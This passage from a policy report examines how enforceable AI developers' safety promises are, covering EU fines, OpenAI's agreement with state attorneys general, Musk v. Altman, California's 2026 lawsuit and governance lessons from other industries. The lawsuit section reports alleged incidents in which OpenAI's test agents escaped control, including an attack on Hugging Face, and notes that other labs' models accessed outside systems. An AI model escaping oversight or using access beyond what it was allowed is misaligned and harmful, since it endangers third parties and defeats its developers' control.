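| **EU, AI Act and code** | Assess and reduce serious risks | European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The company proposes; the Commission can find it inadequate |

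The American penalties are tiny compared with what a developer may gain from breaking a promise. In the earlier invented example, the developer gained $600 million, so a certain fine of $1 million would barely reduce the gain. A company with a turnover of $50 billion could face a European fine of up to $1.5 billion, and a 40% chance of paying that amount would, on average, offset the gain.

The Commission has been able to impose these fines since August 2026. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This gives an outsider the power to stop a model, although the Commission will often use it only after people have started using the model. Neither American law gives a regulator this power.

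The state laws may still matter through publicity. An official finding that a company broke its own safety rules would be harder to dismiss than a complaint from a watchdog group, and customers might react to it even if the fine was trivial.

### What OpenAI agreed with two attorneys general

OpenAI could not set the terms alone when it changed its legal form in October 2025. A nonprofit controlled the company, and state attorneys general supervise charitable assets, so OpenAI wanted assurance that those in California and Delaware would not object.

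The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) notes that OpenAI's first proposal would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the for-profit business. Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings reviewed the plans for more than a year. California Attorney General Rob Bonta investigated for about a year and a half and negotiated extensively with the company, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). The final plan left the nonprofit in control.

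Campaigners and a lawsuit by Elon Musk were also pressing OpenAI to keep the nonprofit in charge, so the two officials may not deserve all the credit. But they could have sued to block the transaction, and OpenAI gave up a structure it had openly wanted. Few of the pledges covered earlier led to such a large change.

#### What OpenAI has to preserve

The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the terms in numbered paragraphs. The most important for safety are these:

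- The nonprofit keeps the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and a power to remove them, for as long as it holds a special class of stock called Class N.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only its mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider the stockholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit and gets "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions through a contract. It can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.
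- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board but may attend all its meetings and receives the same information as its directors.
- Within a year, at least one more director must serve only on the nonprofit's board.
- The company must give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and publish a report on its mission at least once a year.

Ordinary Delaware law lets the directors of a public benefit corporation balance safety against profit, but the second term forbids OpenAI's directors from doing so on safety matters. If they approved a risky release because a delay would hurt the share price, they would breach the charter. The breach would be hard to prove, though, because directors can nearly always cite a reason connected with the mission, such as getting a useful product to more people.

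Delaware's terms are largely the same. JD Supra's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments* describes them as giving the nonprofit exclusive authority to appoint and remove directors, but California's text uses "sole" only for appointments. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had campaigned against the restructuring, wrote in its November 2025 update that the power to remove directors is not exclusive. If others can also remove directors, a director who insists on a costly delay could lose the job even with the nonprofit's support.

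#### What notice OpenAI owes

The nonprofit has to give California at least 21 days' written notice before it agrees to any of the following:

- a change in who controls the company;
- a change to the company's mission;
- a charter amendment that ends its sole right to appoint directors or materially weakens the Class N stock;
- a move of either headquarters out of California.

It must also give advance notice of material changes to the Safety and Security Committee's authority, but the memorandum doesn't say how far in advance. The attorney general can hire experts to review the four changes listed above and charge the nonprofit for reasonable costs. A notice that leaves out required information doesn't count as filed. Senior people from the company must be available to meet with his office every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee must be available twice a year.

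#### What the state can do about a breach

The memorandum would let the nonprofit's directors give up control if they gave the attorney general three weeks' notice. It wouldn't let him veto the decision, but he could use that time to try to change their minds or find legal grounds to stop them. He would probably rely on California's charity law, under which he supervises the nonprofit's assets.

Disputes under the memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The memorandum sets no fines and doesn't describe what a court should order after a breach. The attorney general agreed not to object on the condition that OpenAI's information was accurate and complete, and he reserved his other rights. He could therefore, in theory, reopen the whole restructuring, but a judge would be reluctant to undo it after investors had put in billions of dollars relying on it.

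The agreement is still much harder to escape than a pledge, because neither side can end it without the other's written consent. OpenAI can rewrite its safety framework on its own, but it would need Bonta or his successor to agree to end the memorandum.

#### The first year

The agreement's clearest effect on OpenAI's conduct so far is on the nonprofit's board. At first, Zico Kolter was the only nonprofit director who did not also sit on the company's board. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreement's first year, says Paul Christiano's appointment on 9 September 2026 met the requirement for a second such director about six weeks before the deadline. It calls this the bare minimum because the other nine directors still sit on both boards.

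OpenAI might have recruited an AI safety researcher anyway after the Hugging Face breach. But without the memorandum, it could have put him on both boards, as it did with two finance executives in July. The memorandum required OpenAI to find someone who would sit only on the nonprofit's board, although OpenAI chose the person.

The other terms are harder to check. Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed 20 of them in September and rated OpenAI plainly compliant on five. It presumed compliance on eight more, mostly because there was no sign of a breach, and considered three potentially breached, including the requirement to give the nonprofit enough resources. The coalition found no public evidence that the nonprofit employed anyone to help the part-time members of the Safety and Security Committee oversee the company.

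The coalition has an interest in finding fault, but it faces a real difficulty. The contract that gives the committee its approval right is not public, and OpenAI has not explained which decisions count as "safety and security". The attorney general is entitled to see the contract and can ask which decisions count at his meetings with the company. Everyone else depends on him to notice a breach and take it seriously.

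### Musk v. Altman

Musk's lawsuit shows how little a private person can do when a developer abandons its founding mission. Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and gave it about $44 million between 2016 and 2020. He sued in February 2024, claiming that Sam Altman and others had abandoned the mission for profit, and moved the dispute to federal court that August.

No area of law clearly covers a company that drifts from its purpose, so Musk's lawyers tried many. His *Second Amended Complaint* (2025) listed 21 claims, including breach of charitable trust, unfair competition, false advertising and racketeering. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers narrowed the case before the trial, which began in late April 2026. On 18 May the jury found that Musk had sued too late.

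Statutes of limitations usually start to run when a person knows, or should know, that somebody has wronged them. This works better for a single event, such as a car crash, than for a mission that a company may abandon in small steps over several years. A donor who sues after the first step can show little harm, but by the time the harm is obvious, the deadline for challenging the early steps may have passed.

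Musk faced something like both problems. When he asked the court to block OpenAI's restructuring in advance, the judge called his claim of irreparable harm a stretch. The jury later found that he had brought his other claims too late, so it never had to decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. The two rulings dealt with different questions and don't conflict, but together they left him without a remedy.

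Few private plaintiffs would be better placed than Musk to sue OpenAI. He could at least point to his own donations and years of dealings with the founders, and he could afford a trial. A member of the public who fears a dangerous model has no contract with OpenAI and has not donated to it. But the people rich enough to bring such a case will often have a business reason to do so. Musk owned a competing developer, and OpenAI countersued, claiming he was using the courts to slow it down.

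The suit did produce information. In November 2025, Kolter would not say whether the Safety and Security Committee had ever halted a release. Under oath in May 2026, he said that it had "formally requested a delay of models" twice. He also said that the committee had caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review, and that managers had never pushed back. Not For Private Gain quotes this testimony from the trial transcript.

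This testimony, which emerged from a failed lawsuit, is the best public evidence that the committee's power has changed what OpenAI did. The coalition's account of it leaves out which models the committee delayed, for how long and with what consequences. Managers never objected, perhaps because they respect the committee, or perhaps because it asked only for delays that caused them little trouble. But the committee has formally asked for two delays, so it does not simply approve whatever managers propose.

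The trial also gave critics material for a political campaign. The Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) announced a letter from more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups that asked Bonta to revisit his agreement with OpenAI in light of the new evidence. He had declined to join Musk's lawsuit the year before. He eventually took OpenAI to court, but over the Hugging Face breach.

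### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, Bonta filed suit in the Superior Court in San Francisco against OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company and is supposed to restrain it. The case has two parts, which treat OpenAI's safety promises very differently.

The first is a claim under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Department of Justice alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and with constant oversight. The state alleges that OpenAI in fact deliberately left out or removed safeguards during training and experiments, ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, and did not follow its own internal policies.

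This claim makes a voluntary statement enforceable only indirectly, because the court would ask whether OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive people. That is easier to show for a description of current practice, such as "we monitor every test", than for a hope, such as "we aim to monitor every test". Companies that want to avoid this liability therefore have a reason to state hopes rather than describe what they do.

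The second claim is that OpenAI's unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning an activity that harms or endangers a whole community. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state considers the potential harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users greater than the social value of such testing. The state could win this claim even if OpenAI had never said anything about safety. But the claim is risky because judges have little experience applying nuisance law to AI training and may hesitate to decide how a company should test software.

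According to the state's complaint, OpenAI admitted that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta calls the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". But loss of control can mean much less than an attack on another company, and IBTimes UK cautions that these are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. The public can't tell how serious most of them were. The state complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with blog posts, other public material and redacted messages.

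OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published and to its stronger safeguards. Models from Anthropic and Meta have also gained access to other organisations' systems, so OpenAI has a point about being singled out, but its competitors' conduct doesn't affect whether it described its own testing accurately. No court has ruled on either claim.

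#### What the state wants

California asks for court orders that would make OpenAI change its practices, for the return of money it gained unlawfully, and for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The total penalty depends on what counts as a violation. If the court counted only the 80 incidents, the two named defendants would pay $400,000 in total. California courts have sometimes counted each deceived person as a separate violation, and by that method a million misled users would cost each defendant $2.5 billion.

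A court order could matter more than a financial penalty. If a judge ordered OpenAI to monitor all its tests, or to get an independent expert's approval before running dangerous ones, managers would lose the final say over testing, which the Safety and Security Committee's power to halt releases doesn't cover. Defying the order would be contempt of court, so managers would risk much more than they would by defying a board committee.

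The order might come too late to help with current models. Musk's case took about 27 months from the first filing to the verdict. At METR's estimated doubling rate, the length of software tasks that AI can complete on its own would grow more than 100-fold in that time. A judge can issue a temporary order much sooner, but the state would first have to show that it was likely to win.

#### Why not SB 53 or the memorandum?

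The suit doesn't appear to rest on either measure California had designed for AI developers. Its caption cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute, and its introduction mentions neither SB 53 nor the memorandum. A breach of SB 53 could still support the suit, because the Unfair Competition Law treats a breach of almost any other law as an unlawful business practice.

Prosecutors would understandably prefer the older laws. SB 53 would require them to find a passage in OpenAI's framework that the company had violated, and would cap the fine at $1 million per violation. The memorandum might require them to prove that directors had considered profit when making a safety decision, and it prescribes no penalty. It doesn't prevent them from suing on other grounds, since it leaves both sides' rights in other litigation unchanged.

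Bonta's office began its formal investigation in September, about two months before it sued, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The regular meetings and notices under the memorandum had not prevented the breach, and were unlikely to, because OpenAI must notify the state of changes to its structure but not of escaped agents.

### Do enforceable promises get weaker?

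One common objection to laws like SB 53 is that they punish the companies that promise most. A developer that publishes ten strict rules can be penalized for breaking any of them, while one that publishes three vague rules is almost impossible to sue. If companies choose their own rules and the state punishes breaches, their lawyers will advise them to choose fewer and vaguer rules. The public would then have promises that are legally enforceable but weaker than the voluntary ones they replaced.

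OpenAI provides a good test because it has kept two frameworks at once. Its Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025, five months before California enacted SB 53. In May 2026 it added the Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote specifically to comply with SB 53 and the EU code. Not For Private Gain compares the two and finds the newer one weaker on several points:

| | Preparedness Framework (voluntary) | Frontier Governance Framework (for the law) |
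|---|---|---|
| **A model reaches the "Critical" level** | OpenAI stops further development until it has specified safeguards | No such promise |
| **Outside testers** | OpenAI works with them on evaluations and on tests of its safeguards | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| **Judging thresholds and safeguards** | A task for the Safety Advisory Group | Not assigned to the group |
| **Models used only inside OpenAI** | Covered | Mostly not covered |

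Competition or a change in political mood can't easily explain these differences, since either should have weakened both documents, and the voluntary one was still in force while OpenAI wrote the newer one. The main difference between the documents is that California can fine OpenAI for breaking the newer one. The coalition is a critic of OpenAI, but both texts are public, so readers can check its comparison.

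The gap mattered within months. The Hugging Face breach happened during internal testing, which the newer framework mostly doesn't cover. GPT-6 Astra also reached the Critical level before OpenAI had updated the older framework as promised. California might have been able to seek a penalty if that promise had been in the newer framework, but OpenAI faced only criticism.

Anthropic also separated its legal duties from its voluntary commitments. In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, it published a compliance framework for the law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Two of the leading developers have thus arrived at the same arrangement, though two companies are a small sample.

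OpenAI may have left out its stricter promises because SB 53 didn't ask for them, rather than to avoid fines. A compliance document normally contains only what the law requires. The maximum fine should also be too small to have much influence on a company of OpenAI's size, although lawyers may worry more about a public finding that it broke the law. Whatever the reason, the state can enforce less than OpenAI has promised.

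There is much less evidence that legal liability leads companies to drop their voluntary promises too, which would be more worrying. OpenAI kept its Preparedness Framework and slowed some of Astra's training in August, although the enforceable framework didn't require it to. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, but it cited competition, ambiguous thresholds and a less helpful federal government. Developers were already weakening their pledges before any of these laws applied to them, so they evidently do so even without the threat of a fine.

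If California wins its lawsuit, a developer will no longer be able to protect itself by putting its bold promises in one document and its enforceable ones in another. The deception claim covers public statements in general, including those in a voluntary framework or a blog post. The developer may respond by saying less everywhere or by making sure that what it says is true. The second would be a large improvement. The choice will depend on how much its customers and recruits value detailed promises.

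After the breach, OpenAI also wrote to California's governor to call for stronger rules under SB 53, including shutdown controls and independent audits, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. Sending a letter takes little effort, and a company can safely request rules that it expects to meet more easily than its rivals. Even so, the request is some evidence against the idea that developers always respond to liability by retreating.

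The objection also applies only to laws that enforce a company's own commitments. A developer can't reduce its duties under the EU's AI Act by promising less, because it has to assess and reduce serious risks whatever its framework contains. It also couldn't use vague wording to defeat a nuisance claim. New York's abandoned prohibition on unreasonably risky releases would have worked the same way. Such rules are harder to enforce, because the enforcer has to decide what level of risk is acceptable without a text the company has already accepted. A regulator who knows less about the models than the developer does may get this wrong.

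The attorneys general's agreement avoids the problem differently. OpenAI made unusually strict promises because it wanted something in return, and it can't weaken them on its own. But a state can only bargain like this when a company needs its consent, which is rare. OpenAI reportedly plans to list its shares in 2027 or sooner. If the listing would materially weaken the nonprofit's Class N rights, California will have 21 days' notice to decide whether to oppose the listing.

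## Evidence from other industries

AI developers provide only a handful of cases, and there are no similar companies without a pledge or committee to compare them with. Older industries have hundreds of companies and decades of records, which allow better comparisons. American chemical companies made a joint safety pledge, and nuclear operators agreed to inspections backed by penalties. Banks gave their risk officers more authority, and a German law put workers on company boards. Meta's Oversight Board makes both binding rulings and non-binding recommendations.

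### The chemical industry's pledge

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another, so careful companies suffered along with careless ones. In October 1989 the industry's main American trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to join.

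The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. Each company chose its own targets and assessed its own progress. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but by the late 1990s it had never done so. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". An AI developer's safety framework works in much the same way.

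King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members of the chemical industry's self-regulation programme cut their toxic emissions faster than other chemical companies. They used the reports that American plants must file with the Environmental Protection Agency, covering 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Of these companies, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

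They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated what a plant of a given size and type would normally emit in a given year, and scored each plant on the difference:

relative emissions = actual emissions − expected emissions

A company improved if its average score fell from one year to the next. The table shows the difference in yearly improvement between members and the companies or plants King and Lenox compared them with. Negative numbers mean members improved more slowly, and standard errors are in brackets.

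| Comparison, 1990–1996 | Companies | Plants |
|---|---|---|
| Members and non-members, adjusted for size, past emissions and other differences | −0.045 (0.014) | −0.021 (0.008) |
| The same company or plant inside and outside the programme | −0.070 (0.040) | −0.009 (0.021) |

The gap of 0.045 is small, about a ninth of the standard deviation of companies' yearly changes, but it is in the wrong direction. The comparisons in the second row are not statistically significant, partly because they depend on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. King and Lenox are therefore cautious about concluding that the programme slowed its members down, but they are more confident that it didn't speed them up.

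Total emissions show a similar pattern. After 1989, non-members' yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rate rose by less than 2. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, so members could truthfully report great progress since their pledge. Only the comparison with non-members shows that the pledge probably wasn't the reason. Similarly, if an AI developer's safeguards have improved since it signed a commitment, that alone doesn't show that the commitment caused the improvement.

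#### Who joined, and why

Companies with higher emissions than others in their line of business were more likely to join. King and Lenox suggest that membership may have worked as a "smoke screen", because a poor performer could look like everyone else and, after an accident, could say it had followed accepted practice. The companies that signed the White House commitments also looked alike until Wang and colleagues scored them.

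But the companies that joined may have differed from the rest in ways the data don't capture. Members may have reported their emissions more honestly, for example, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. The study also covers only pollution, although the codes dealt with accidents and workers' safety too.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to solve the selection problem. They followed 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001, and predicted whether a company would join from the features of its other plants, which should influence the company's decision without directly affecting pollution at the plant in question. They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. The method's weak point is that one company's plants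 share the same senior managers, so careless management could affect both the other plants' features and the pollution at this one.

Voluntary programmes don't always fail. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) report that researchers disagree substantially, with some finding such programmes quite effective and others finding them useless or harmful. The favourable studies they cite looked at an Environmental Protection Agency programme, while Responsible Care was the industry's own. King and Lenox also suggest that Responsible Care may have helped by turning public attention to companies outside it. If so, comparing members with non-members makes the programme look worse than it was. A pledge by Anthropic could have a similar effect if it led customers to ask harder questions of xAI.

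The chemical industry tightened its Responsible Care programme. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the programme's defenders responded to the study by citing a new management system and a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. From 2005, every member had to obtain independent certification. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that credits his and Lenox's work with a direct role in improving Responsible Care. He thinks such programmes need impartial compliance checks, and pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation to discipline members.

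There are few leading AI developers, and journalists and researchers know them by name, so a developer that breaks its word may lose more than a chemical company would have. But outsiders know much less about the harm. King and Lenox could show that Responsible Care was weak only because the law made plants report their emissions in pounds. AI developers publish no comparable measure of how much danger their models create, so a safety pledge could fail just as badly without anyone being able to show it.

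It would also be hard to tell whether AI audits work without a comparison group. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* uses data on 1,460 chemical facilities from 1995 to 2010 to compare accidents at sites run by members of a self-regulation programme with accidents at similar non-member sites, before and after certification became mandatory for members. If every leading AI developer hires an auditor at about the same time, as the White House accord asks its signatories to do, there will be no unaudited ones to compare them with.

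### Nuclear inspectors with a regulator behind them

American electricity companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Its teams, which include experienced staff from other companies' plants, inspect and grade each nuclear plant. INPO keeps the grades from the public, but the industry's chief executives hear how their plants compare.

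In his 1994 history of INPO, the political scientist Joseph Rees concluded that it had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. According to King and Lenox, Rees described the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that can close a plant, as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO had twice shown the Commission its assessment of a plant. The Commission then inspected the plant itself, and in one case it ordered a shutdown.

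The nuclear industry's mutual insurer requires companies to belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) and considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums. A badly run plant therefore costs its owner more to insure, even if it never has an accident.

Nuclear operators also faced less competition than chemical companies. Regulators set many of their prices, and a company that closed a reactor for repairs rarely lost customers to a less careful rival. In the earlier condition for keeping a pledge, p × L ≥ G, inspection raised the chance of discovery (p), the regulator and the insurer raised the loss (L), and weak competition kept the gain from cheating (G) low. Responsible Care did much less to change any of the three.

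INPO's success is harder to prove than Responsible Care's failure. Every company that runs a nuclear plant in the United States belongs to INPO, so there are no non-members to compare, and no one can measure its effect. Safety might have improved a good deal without INPO, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and the accident showed owners that they could lose an entire reactor.

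METR's access to Anthropic resembles INPO's inspections but lacks most of the backing those inspections had. No developer needs a good report from METR to buy insurance, and neither California's nor New York's AI law lets a regulator take a model off the market. Insurers could help only if developers expected to pay for the harm they caused. A nuclear accident does much of its damage to the owner's reactor, whereas a dangerous AI model would mostly hurt other people. Courts have barely begun to decide when the model's developer is liable for that harm.

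Peer inspection would also be awkward, because INPO's inspectors learn by moving between companies and AI developers may not let embedded evaluators do the same. Competition is the hardest difference to remove. An AI developer that pauses to fix a problem can lose its lead within months, and no regulator sets its prices.

### Risk officers at American banks

Banks before the 2008 financial crisis had a problem much like that of AI developers. Traders and lenders earned bonuses for taking risks, and the people who were supposed to restrain them worked for the same company. Some banks gave those people high rank and direct access to the board, while others treated them as a formality.

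Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, measured this difference with a risk management index. The index covers whether a bank has a chief risk officer, whether the officer is a senior executive, how their pay compares with the chief executive's, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee is. These features indicate real authority better than a job title does, since a bank is unlikely to ignore someone it pays nearly as much as its chief executive.

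During the crisis, banks that had scored higher beforehand had lower tail risk (the danger of rare but very large losses), fewer loans in default, and better operating and stock-market results. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score was followed by lower tail risk and a higher return on assets. An earlier version, Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), finds the same relationship between risk controls and risk at 74 large bank groups from 2000 to 2008.

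The main weakness is self-selection. A cautious board may both appoint a strong risk officer and avoid dangerous loans, in which case the officer may have made little difference. The 2010 version partly addresses this by comparing each bank with itself in different years, which removes the effect of any lasting difference in culture between banks. It also adjusts for size, profitability and how closely the chief executive's pay follows the share price, and allows for the possibility that past risk shaped later controls. But these methods can't fully rule out that a bank became more cautious and strengthened its risk controls for the same reason.

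The same problem affects evidence about AI developers. Anthropic's founders created a trust because they were already worried about dangerous AI, so careful conduct by the company is not enough to show that the trust works.

A law that forces companies to appoint risk officers makes self-selection less of a problem. After the crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act required larger banks to have a risk committee, and the largest to also have a chief risk officer who reported to both the chief executive and the committee. But the law could not ensure that anyone listened to them. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Function on Bank Risk* considers the possibility that banks complied but treated the new roles as "nothing more than a nuisance". A developer that sets up a safety committee only because it signed the White House accord could treat the committee the same way.

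The bank research suggests checking whether an AI developer's head of safety is a senior executive, earns about as much as the head of research and can go to the board without permission. At OpenAI, the head of safety systems reports to an executive who is also responsible for research progress, which would count against the company on an index based on these checks.

Expecting the same results at AI developers would be a mistake, though. The losses Ellul and Yerramilli studied fell largely on the banks and showed up in their accounts and share prices. Banks with stronger risk controls also earned more, so in most years the risk officers were probably protecting shareholders from bad bets. A safety officer at an AI developer may have to refuse something that would be very profitable for the company and dangerous for everyone else. The banks' results are weak evidence of whether a chief executive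 would accept that refusal.

### Workers on German boards

A German reform comes much closer to an experiment, because a company's founding date determined who sat on its board. Large German companies have two boards. The executive board runs the business. The supervisory board appoints and monitors the executives, can dismiss them, and approves major decisions such as large investments. Until 1994, nearly all stock corporations had to let their workers elect a third of the supervisory board.

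Parliament then abolished the requirement for worker directors in stock corporations founded on or after 10 August 1994, unless they had more than 500 employees. Older companies had to keep theirs. The cutoff was a last-minute political compromise, so founders had little chance to choose which side of it they fell on. Courts have since upheld it.

*Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2020) compared stock corporations founded in the two years before the cutoff with those founded in the two years after. As a check, it also compared older and newer limited liability companies, which the reform didn't affect. Any difference that appeared in both comparisons would probably come from the companies' age or the state of the economy when they started.

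The law changed who sat on the boards. Among smaller listed companies, workers held 29.9% of the seats in those founded before 1994 and 3% in those founded after. But the worker directors apparently didn't win higher pay. After adjusting for differences between workers, the estimated effect on wages was between 0.4% and 2.3%, depending on the method, and the more precise methods ruled out an effect above 4%. Pay was no more equal within companies, and workers got no larger share of their company's income.

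Jäger and colleagues found no sign that companies with worker directors struggled to raise capital. Economists had predicted they would, since investors would expect workers to take the returns. The central estimates are that these companies had roughly 55% to 80% more buildings, equipment and other fixed assets per worker. Those figures are very uncertain, and the smallest plausible effects are close to zero, but they make a large fall in investment unlikely. Profits did not clearly change.

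#### Why seats changed so little

Shareholders always kept a majority on the supervisory board, so worker directors could speak but couldn't win a contested vote. Worker directors also owed their legal duty to the company, not to the people who elected them. The supervisory board doesn't set wages directly. Shareholders also care a great deal about wages, and Jäger and colleagues, drawing on Aghion and Tirole, suggest that a minority may gain real authority only over matters that the majority doesn't care much about.

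Later research found similar results. *Worker Voice and Firm Governance* (Jäger and Schoefer, 2026) reports that a 1991 Finnish law giving workers a say in companies with at least 150 employees had small positive effects on wages and larger ones on productivity. French companies that added worker directors in 2015 had results similar to the German and Finnish ones, although French labour relations are more hostile. Across 14 European democracies, ten major reforms between 1960 and 2019 had no significant effect on wage or productivity growth, though national figures are too imprecise to rule out modest effects.

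Jäger, Noy and Schoefer (2022) write in *What Does Codetermination Do?* that workers in countries with codetermination laws already had considerable informal influence, so formal seats may have given them little new influence. Formal seats could likewise give little to safety staff at a developer whose researchers can already threaten to leave.

The German evidence gives reason to doubt that a few independent directors can control an AI developer. Anthropic's trust elects three of seven directors by itself, more than a third but not a majority. Directors without a majority may be better at passing on information than at blocking what the other directors want.

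The German results also suggest that investors need not be alarmed by a few outside directors. But worker directors may have cost shareholders little because they changed little, and a board that could hold back a profitable AI model for a year might cost investors far more.

The German results are also hard to apply to AI because most of the companies were small, and Jäger and colleagues measured wages and investment, not safety. A supervisory board might have more influence over one large decision, such as whether to release a model, than over thousands of workers' pay. But the researchers could observe these companies for up to 20 years after the reform, while an AI developer may replace its main models several times before a new board has learned how the company works.

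### Meta's Oversight Board

Companies with pledges usually differ from companies with outside decision-makers in many other ways, which makes the two approaches hard to compare. Meta's Oversight Board avoids some of this difficulty because the same people issue both binding and non-binding decisions to the same company. Its members, who include lawyers, journalists and former politicians, review how Meta moderates Facebook, Instagram and Threads. A separate trust, funded by Meta, pays them.

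| | Ruling on an individual post | Policy recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| **What Meta promised** | To carry it out unless doing so could break the law | To consider it and reply publicly |
| **Compliance that the board reported in December 2025** | Meta had consistently followed its rulings | Meta had acted on about 75% of more than 300 |
| **Usual cost** | Restoring or removing one post | Anything from clearer wording to new staff and software |

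Much of the apparent advantage of binding decisions in these figures could come from how easy they are to carry out. Meta can restore a post in seconds and loses almost nothing by doing so. A recommendation may require it to review millions of posts differently, hire moderators who speak more languages, or offend a government. Even a company that had never promised to obey the rulings might follow nearly all of them just to avoid bad publicity.

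The 75% is also hard to interpret. It is the board's own count, and the board has an interest in showing its influence. In some recommendations, the board asks Meta only to explain or translate a rule, and Meta may have been planning some of the other changes anyway. A fair test would compare binding and non-binding decisions that are about equally burdensome for Meta, but under the board's division of powers, most of the burdensome decisions are non-binding recommendations.

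A 2023 case shows the difference between the Oversight Board's orders and its recommendations. Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, had threatened his political opponents with violence in a Facebook video, which Meta had left up because of its news value. The board ordered Meta to remove the video and recommended suspending his accounts for at least six months. Meta removed the video but refused to suspend him. Suspending the head of a government was riskier for Meta than removing one video, because it could have led to retaliation against its services in Cambodia.

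The board's 2021 decision on Donald Trump was probably its most consequential. It upheld the suspension Facebook had imposed after the attack on the US Capitol, but objected that the suspension had no end date and gave the company six months to choose a proper penalty. Facebook chose two years. The board forced the company to make a decision it had avoided, but left the difficult part, the length of the suspension, to the company's managers.

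Meta's largest policy changes may not go through its Oversight Board. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its American fact-checking programme and loosen its rules on hateful speech. That April the board criticised the company for making the changes hastily. The board could still rule on individual posts under the new rules, but it had no power to stop Meta from adopting those rules.

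An order to hold back an AI model would have to be binding, like the rulings of Meta's Oversight Board, and as expensive to follow as the board's most expensive recommendations. Holding back a leading model could cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so Meta's record of obeying cheap rulings is poor evidence that managers at an AI developer would obey such an order.

Developers could more easily copy the board's openness. It publishes its rulings with reasons, and Meta has to answer its recommendations in public, so anyone can see what the company refused. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee keeps its proceedings confidential. It would still need to protect some details of unreleased models, but it could publish how often it has asked for a delay and whether managers agreed.
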